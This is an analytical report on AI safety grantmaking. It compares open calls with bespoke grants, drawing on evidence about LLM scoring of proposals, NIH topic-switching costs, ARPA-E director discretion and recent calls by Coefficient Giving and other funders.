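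Some evidence suggests that AI could help with screening. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had six open-weight models score 2,267 British applications and compared their scores with the original reviews. The best model's scores correlated at 0.19 with an individual reviewer's, while reviewers' scores correlated at 0.24 with each other. By this undemanding standard, the model was only slightly worse than another reviewer. It did much worse at matching panel members, at 0.14 against 0.38. Yusuf thinks such scores might help to identify the weakest proposals, but not to make final decisions. The models were small and well behind the best available in 2026, so the results probably understate what AI can do now.

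The researcher who ran the corrigibility call used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, as a second reader for 93 applications. The two gave the same verdict 73 percent of the time, but the researcher pointed out that rejecting every application would have matched even more often. The disagreements were more useful, because in most cases where only one of them considered an applicant promising, the researcher reread the application and ended up agreeing with Claude. This improved the decisions but didn't save time, since it took about 13 hours, some of which went to other things.

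The same researcher held obviously AI-written text against applicants, but regretted that this could hurt talented outsiders who needed help to write a convincing proposal. Such outsiders are among the people an open call is supposed to reach.

### Value per hour

Programs can rank differently on evaluator hours per grant, per dollar and per unit of value. The available evidence roughly indicates hours per grant for open calls, perhaps within a factor of two. Hours per dollar then depend mostly on grant size. For bespoke grants, the evidence is little more than staff members' impressions, such as Muehlhauser's ranking of grant types by staff time.

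The value of the funded work matters more than the hours spent evaluating it. If an open call takes 160 hours per £1 million and bespoke grants take 100, the call is still the better use of staff time as long as its projects do more than 1.6 times as much good per pound. A gap of that size is plausible in either direction, and evaluation hours don't measure it.

Review scores are a poor measure of a proposal's value. In *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, Trattner and LaRosa (2026) compare two proposals to study AI news systems. One covers a little-studied language for which no dataset exists, and the other covers a popular English system for which the data and early results are ready. A panel could reasonably call the second more feasible, but if panels always do so, the first language will remain little studied. New alignment ideas often have the same disadvantage.

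Funders would get better evidence by following unsuccessful applicants as well as winners. AISI, for example, could check in two years whether the 41 teams whose full proposals didn't win funding went on to do similar research with other money.

The FTX Future Fund's early estimate seems to be the only one published so far that compares an open call with other methods by value per hour, and it favored the other methods.

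## What an open call gives up in flexibility and fit

An open call may leave a funder with worse projects, even if it saves time. The people best suited to the work the funder most wants may not apply. The funder's priorities may change after it publishes its topics, and the rules may stop staff from turning a flawed proposal into a good project. AI safety funders have published little evidence on these problems, but there are relevant studies of US science agencies.

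### The price of a new research topic

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets most scientists propose their own topics. It also issues targeted calls, which typically set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow subject such as pediatric brain tumors. NIH staff told the Harvard economist Kyle Myers that they use these calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where NIH has no active grants. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) uses the calls to estimate how much money it takes to move a scientist to a new topic.

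Myers paired each of roughly 140,000 scientists with the targeted calls they could have entered, which gave about 20 million pairs. For each pair, an algorithm compared the text of the call with the scientist's earlier papers and gave extra weight to rare terms. Myers then estimated what made scientists apply. In simplified form:

chance of applying = a × similarity + b × money − c × expected rivals + other factors

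The ratio of a to b measures how much extra money makes up for a call being further from a scientist's past work. The equation has to include the expected number of rivals because a larger pot attracts more competitors, and leaving them out would make scientists seem less drawn to money than they are. Scientists can't observe their rivals in advance, so Myers predicted the number from how close everyone else's work was to the call.

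Similarity to a call's topic mattered much more than money in whether scientists applied. On average, a scientist had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of applying to a given call. In one version of the model in the appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science*, a one-standard-deviation increase added 17.5 in 10,000 to that chance for similarity and about 4 in 10,000 for money. Most of the response came from a small group of scientists already very close to the topic. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

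*Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimates that getting a scientist to change their work by 30 percent costs about $4 million, more than NIH awards through any of its common grant types. The abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimates that a one-standard-deviation change costs an extra $1 million a year, or four times the usual funding. NIH grants in the study lasted about five years on average, so the earlier estimate comes to about $5 million per grant, which is at least in the same range as the later one.

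One standard deviation isn't a big change, either. In Myers's example, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. One standard deviation is about the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys next and testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

Targeted grants affected what the winners studied. Myers compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH's budget. Winners published more papers than losers did, and the winners' papers were closer to the goals of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years.

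Targeted calls can still be a good use of money even if getting scientists to switch topics is expensive. In the earlier draft, Myers concluded that directed and undirected research had similar costs and benefits. In the published version, Myers found that targeted grants attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost.

### Switching costs in AI safety

If AI researchers were as hard to draw into new topics as biomedical scientists, most AI safety grants would be far too small to get them to switch. The average was about $180,000 in FLI's 2015 competition and $200,000 in OpenAI's Fast Grants. Grants of that size would mostly attract researchers who could qualify without changing their work much. The relabelling that worried Open Philanthropy in 2017 is therefore roughly what we should expect when grants are small and switching is hard, even if every applicant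 is honest.

Switching topics is probably easier in AI, though. Myers notes that a single piece of biomedical lab equipment routinely costs more than $100,000. A machine learning researcher who moves from making models accurate to making them hard to sabotage can keep the same computers and most of the same skills. Many potential applicants are students who haven't committed to a topic yet. Still, a researcher has to learn a new literature and may worry about publishing in an unfamiliar field, and AI companies can offer far more money than a grant does.

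Myers's measure is also hard to apply to newcomers from other fields. Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, economists who won an Alignment Project award, plan to apply their existing theories of rules and incentives to AI systems. An algorithm that compares texts would presumably count this as a big change, but the two may find it fairly easy because their methods stay the same. The algorithm may also record a change of direction when winners start using a call's vocabulary in their papers, even if their research has hardly changed.

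I think this evidence supports open calls less strongly for topics that few people work on or near. NIH can issue a call on brain tumors and expect replies from an established field, but hardly anyone has spent a career on verifying AI treaties. That may help explain why Coefficient's governance call didn't fill the gaps Muehlhauser described. For a topic like that, a funder would have to persuade people to switch from distant fields, and funding seems least effective at getting people to do that.

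Myers was surprised that almost no major science funder pays researchers to change fields without expecting immediate results. AI safety fellowships come fairly close, although most fellows are also supposed to produce a paper.

### How well the 2025 topics have aged

Coefficient doesn't appear to have published a new ranking of the 21 research areas in its 2025 technical call, so we can only compare the old ranking with what funders did later. That comparison gives different results for three of the areas.

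In its guide, Open Philanthropy starred the first entry, on jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment. Interest in this area has lasted. Eighteen months later, *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), from the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, included a section on understanding how alignment fails.

Unlearning, or making a model forget dangerous information, had neither a star nor a dagger. Open Philanthropy's required test involves an attacker with full access to the weights. Every developer faces this attacker after releasing a model's weights to the public, as Thinking Machines had just done with two models. Thinking Machines' 2026 list begins with ways to make such models safer, including training that improves a model's skill at defending against cyberattacks while barely improving its skill at carrying them out. This isn't quite unlearning, but it addresses the same concern. Thinking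 Machines may rank the topic higher only because of what it sells, so the ranking is weak evidence that the topic has become more important to funders generally.

The clearest apparent reversal is on "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", which Open Philanthropy marked with a dagger to indicate a high bar. In 2026 it gave $160 million, four times what it had planned to spend on all 21 areas, to Resolution, whose founders want to make progress on alignment before superintelligence arrives. However, a high bar is compatible with one very large grant, and Resolution's research may not all count as moonshots. Resolution's leader had been chief scientist at AISI. Coefficient may still be reluctant to judge a moonshot from a stranger's 300-word pitch, but willing to support one from someone whose work it can examine in detail.

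The headings have probably aged better than the details. In the entry on backdoors, Coefficient asked for hidden triggers that could survive the best defenses, and named three papers as examples. Applicants can still attempt this, though the best defenses have probably changed. The entry on alternatives to adversarial training depended more on when it was written, because it suggested building on three lines of then-recent work. Coefficient now warns at the top of the guide that some of it may be outdated, though this seems to be a standard notice on pages published under its old name.

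Thinking Machines kept its list "non-exhaustive on purpose" and invited any safety project that could use its credits, so that an old list wouldn't exclude a new idea. Being this open is easier when the grants are up to $50,000 in credits for the company's own service, since a poor choice wastes little cash. A funder giving out $5 million at a time would have to read many more unsuitable proposals, or investigate proposals more carefully, to be equally open.

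### The forecasting call

A change of priorities can also make a call out of date before the funder has chosen any winners. Coefficient Giving invited proposals for AI systems that make forecasts more accurate or useful, and for tools and research that help AI models reason soundly. It planned to spend $8 million to $10 million on proposals received by February 6, 2026. Most grants were to be $100,000 to $1 million, so the budget would cover perhaps 16 to 20 projects of average size.

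Coefficient stopped accepting applications on February 7. On February 25 it announced that it was winding down its whole Forecasting Fund. It would still evaluate the proposals it had received, but expected to fund fewer than it had announced. It had promised applicants a reply within six to eight weeks, so anyone who applied near the deadline could easily have still been waiting when Coefficient announced the closure.

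Coefficient didn't explain the decision in its notice, and it doesn't seem to have said how many projects it eventually funded. We can't tell whether the topic had become less valuable or other programs had become more attractive. But the subject was moving quickly. In the call, Coefficient predicted that AI would soon match or outperform the best human forecasters, yet projects could last up to two years.

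The episode suggests that a published call limits a funder less than one might think. Coefficient changed course within three weeks of the deadline, and the applicants bore much of the loss. Bespoke grants would have meant disappointing only the people its staff were already talking to, but the open call meant contacting everyone who had written a proposal. Some of these applicants may be slower to answer Coefficient's next call.

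Coefficient kept its promise to read the applications. A funder that wants to stay flexible could also publish a minimum budget that it commits to spending, and describe anything above it as uncertain. Applicants could then decide how much work an application is worth.

### Discretion inside an open call

The forecasting call also allowed staff to reshape proposals. Applicants who passed the first stage would be introduced to a grant investigator, and the two could "clarify and evolve" the project and settle the budget. So a funder that publishes a call can still adjust projects and use judgment in choosing between them.

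ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds risky energy technology, gives its staff even more freedom. Its program directors are technical experts hired for three-year terms. Each director sets a technical goal, publishes a call, collects short concept papers and invites some applicants to write full proposals. Outside experts score those proposals, but the director can ignore the scores, and the head of the agency nearly always accepts the director's recommendations.

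Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, examined how directors used this freedom on 1,216 full proposals submitted between 2009 and 2015. They compared the projects each program funded with those it would have funded by average score alone. For example, one program on batteries for electric vehicles chose 9 of 74 proposals, so they labeled any winner ranked below ninth by average score as "promoted".

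Of the 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 percent were promoted. The directors took reviewers' scores into account, and one extra point on the five-point scale raised a proposal's chance of selection by 19 percentage points. But among proposals with the same average score, they tended to choose those that reviewers disagreed about. They favored proposals that at least one reviewer rated highly, even if another gave a low score. They were also more likely to fund a proposal that a reviewer had called "creative".

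Promoted projects did about as well as the others in the short term:

| Result by the end of the study | All finished projects | Difference for promoted projects | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 points | ±15 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 points | ±23 |
| Private funding, a product or other market activity | 32% | +3.1 points | ±17 |
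| Any of these | 75% | +4.2 points | ±14 |
| All of these | 8% | −1.6 points | ±15 |

The differences adjust for the technical program, the type of organization and the size of the award. The margins of error are wide enough that a fairly large advantage or disadvantage is possible. But when Goldstein and Kearney defined promotion by a proposal's lowest score, promoted projects were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 points less likely to produce any of the results in the table.

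The study also can't show what ARPA-E gave up, because nobody tracked the high-scoring proposals that directors rejected, which might have done better than anything the agency funded. Early papers and patents are also a poor measure of the agency's goal, which is for a few technologies to transform the energy system. Kearney invests for a firm that supports some ARPA-E-funded companies, though the results are modest enough that this isn't a great worry.

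There is good evidence that reviewers' scores are informative. Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?* presents a study of more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008, in which grants with better scores consistently had better research outcomes. This is compatible with the low agreement between reviewers found in other studies, because a score can be a poor guide to one proposal and still be right more often than chance over thousands of them. A funder that lets staff overrule reviewers should therefore probably still show staff the scores.

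ARPA-E can also change a project after it starts. The US National Academies say its staff alter milestones, budgets and timelines when necessary. In Goldstein and Kearney's data, the average project was planned to last 2.2 years but lasted 2.7, and its award grew from $2.1 million to $2.4 million.

Most of the inflexibility comes from how a funder runs its call. AISI's standard contracts and public answers to questions made it hard to treat one applicant differently, although its research sponsors could still improve a proposal before the final review. A private foundation has fewer obligations to treat everyone alike. It still needs staff time to discuss changes with applicants, though, and reshaping 60 projects would use up some of the savings that made the call attractive.

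### Whether bespoke grants favor familiar people

Grantmakers can only approach people they have heard of or whom their contacts recommend. According to MATS, active grantmaking on Coefficient's technical team includes interviewing outside experts and pitching neglected work to potential grantees. Someone with no connection to the field is unlikely to be contacted, however good their ideas are.

Large grants to well-known groups are easy to find, but they don't show favoritism. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. Redwood investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's AI agents, and a funder may reasonably prefer a group that can already do this kind of work. To show bias, we would need to find equally promising groups that Coefficient overlooked because it didn't know about them, and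 Coefficient can't have a list of those.

Nobody seems to have measured how often AI safety funders already knew the people they funded, through either bespoke grants or open calls. Grant investigators could easily record whether anyone on staff had met each grantee beforehand, and funders could publish the totals for each type of grant. A large difference would show that open calls reach different people, though not that those people do better work.

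Open competitions can favor insiders too. In Myers's data, about 20 percent of applicants to targeted NIH calls were new investigators, compared with 26 percent of applicants who chose their own topics, possibly because established scientists are more likely to have published something close to the announced subject. The Institute for Progress points out that the average age of NIH's lead researchers rose from 39 in 1980 to 51 in 2008, under a system of open applications and peer review. Scientists in general were also getting older and training for longer, so the review process is at most part of the explanation.

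This means a funder has to work to reach outsiders even when anyone may apply. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals*, a $10 million program backed by ten philanthropies, invites applications from people who have not usually seen themselves as having a role in AI's impact. It funds work led by communities in the United States, such as workers, students and artists, and that work is mostly outside AI safety. Its results would still be worth watching, because a technical safety call could recruit outsiders in a similar way.

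### Combining a public call with active grantmaking

Some funders now decide fairly precisely what is missing, then ask the public who can provide it. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call run with Macroscopic Ventures, offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safe. The call suggests, for example, that these countries could verify agreements as neutral parties, which is close to one of the gaps on Muehlhauser's list.

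The first application should take under an hour, and Astralis aims to decide within eight weeks. Because every proposal concerns the same theme, reviewers can learn the background once and compare the projects directly. The deadline was October 23, so it is too early to know whether the call found anyone to do the verification work. Because the theme covers everything from research to convening, Astralis could well receive 50 decent policy papers and no verification project.

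A funder that needs one particular project could publish a call for that project alone. This would show clearly whether anybody wanted to do it, and if no good replies came, staff would know to start recruiting. But the whole effort would produce at most one or two grants. Writing and publicizing the call might take nearly as long as phoning the ten people most likely to be interested, so it makes most sense when staff don't know whom to phone.

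Inviting applicants to revise is a cheaper way to improve fit. It works best when someone has the right skills but has misunderstood the call or left out an important test. It helps little when the applicant lacks those skills, and Myers's results suggest that applicants will resist changes that take them far from their own research. A funder might reasonably offer one revision to applicants just below the bar and reject the rest.

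A more ambitious proposal is to have strategists design projects for others to carry out. This would let people do the part they are good at, whether that is working out what the field lacks or running a project.

A very detailed plan could cause trouble if the project's new leader needed the strategist's approval for every change. A two-year plan for an AI safety project can go out of date even faster than a topic list, and the leader will usually learn things the strategist didn't know. The strategist would have to stay available to help or give the leader real freedom to change the plan.

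ARPA-E takes a middle course by specifying the result and leaving the method open. Its battery call asked for a system costing $250 or less per kilowatt-hour, when lithium-ion systems typically cost $800 to $1,200. Teams could try new materials, new manufacturing processes or batteries without lithium, and Goldstein and Kearney report that directors often backed several approaches to the same target. The closest equivalent in the 2025 AI safety call was the rule that forgotten information must stay forgotten even when an attacker has the model's weights. Targets like this are harder to write for policy work, where success can't be measured by a figure like cost per kilowatt-hour.

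Evaluators at Lightcone Commons, a platform that shares grants among several donors, assess applications from the public and also scout for projects that haven't applied. An evaluator who has just read a hundred proposals should have a good idea of what is missing and can go looking for it. Donors don't have to commit money in advance and can leave at any time. That gives them a lot of flexibility, but applicants can't be sure how much money will be available.

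### Where Coefficient still uses open calls

Coefficient Giving closed its AI governance call in January 2026, and its annual letter included more "proactive and ambitious grantmaking" among its goals for the year. But it later opened new calls in other fields, so it evidently hadn't decided that open calls were a poor tool in general.

In biosecurity, Coefficient Giving asked for expressions of interest of up to 500 words by May 11, 2026. The team expected to direct more than $100 million in grants that year, including grants made outside the call. It said that people with exciting proposals are often too slow to ask for funding, and encouraged them to write even if their plans were unfinished. A public call can solve this problem because the projects already exist in some form and the funder only has to hear about them. Coefficient directed people who wanted to move into biosecurity but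 had no project yet to a separate program for career changes, which is close to the support for switching that Myers found missing at science agencies.

The global health team used an open call for a different reason. Few people worked on how advanced AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries, so Coefficient could hardly rely on its existing contacts. The team offered $10 million to $30 million for this work and accepted applications until August 21. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* notes that the program was interested in new organizations and bringing new voices into an emerging field. The program also excluded projects that merely develop AI tools for particular health problems, which should have kept out a lot of existing research relabeled to fit the call.

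In September 2026, Coefficient Giving used a call to look for other grantmakers. It invited proposals for "Launchpad Funds", new or growing funds that would each tackle an important problem in global health and wellbeing. It expected to make at least ten grants of $200,000 to $10 million, and at least three of $10 million to $50 million or more. It hopes the chosen funds can attract and spend over $100 million from other donors.

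Supporting new grantmaking funds through an open call could add capacity without Coefficient having to hire all the staff itself. But its staff first have to judge whether each applicant can choose good grants, which is harder than judging a single project and takes years to check. A mistake would also affect every grant the new fund makes. Because the awards are so large, Coefficient can justify investigating each finalist as thoroughly as it would for a bespoke grant, and use the public call mainly to find people it didn't know.
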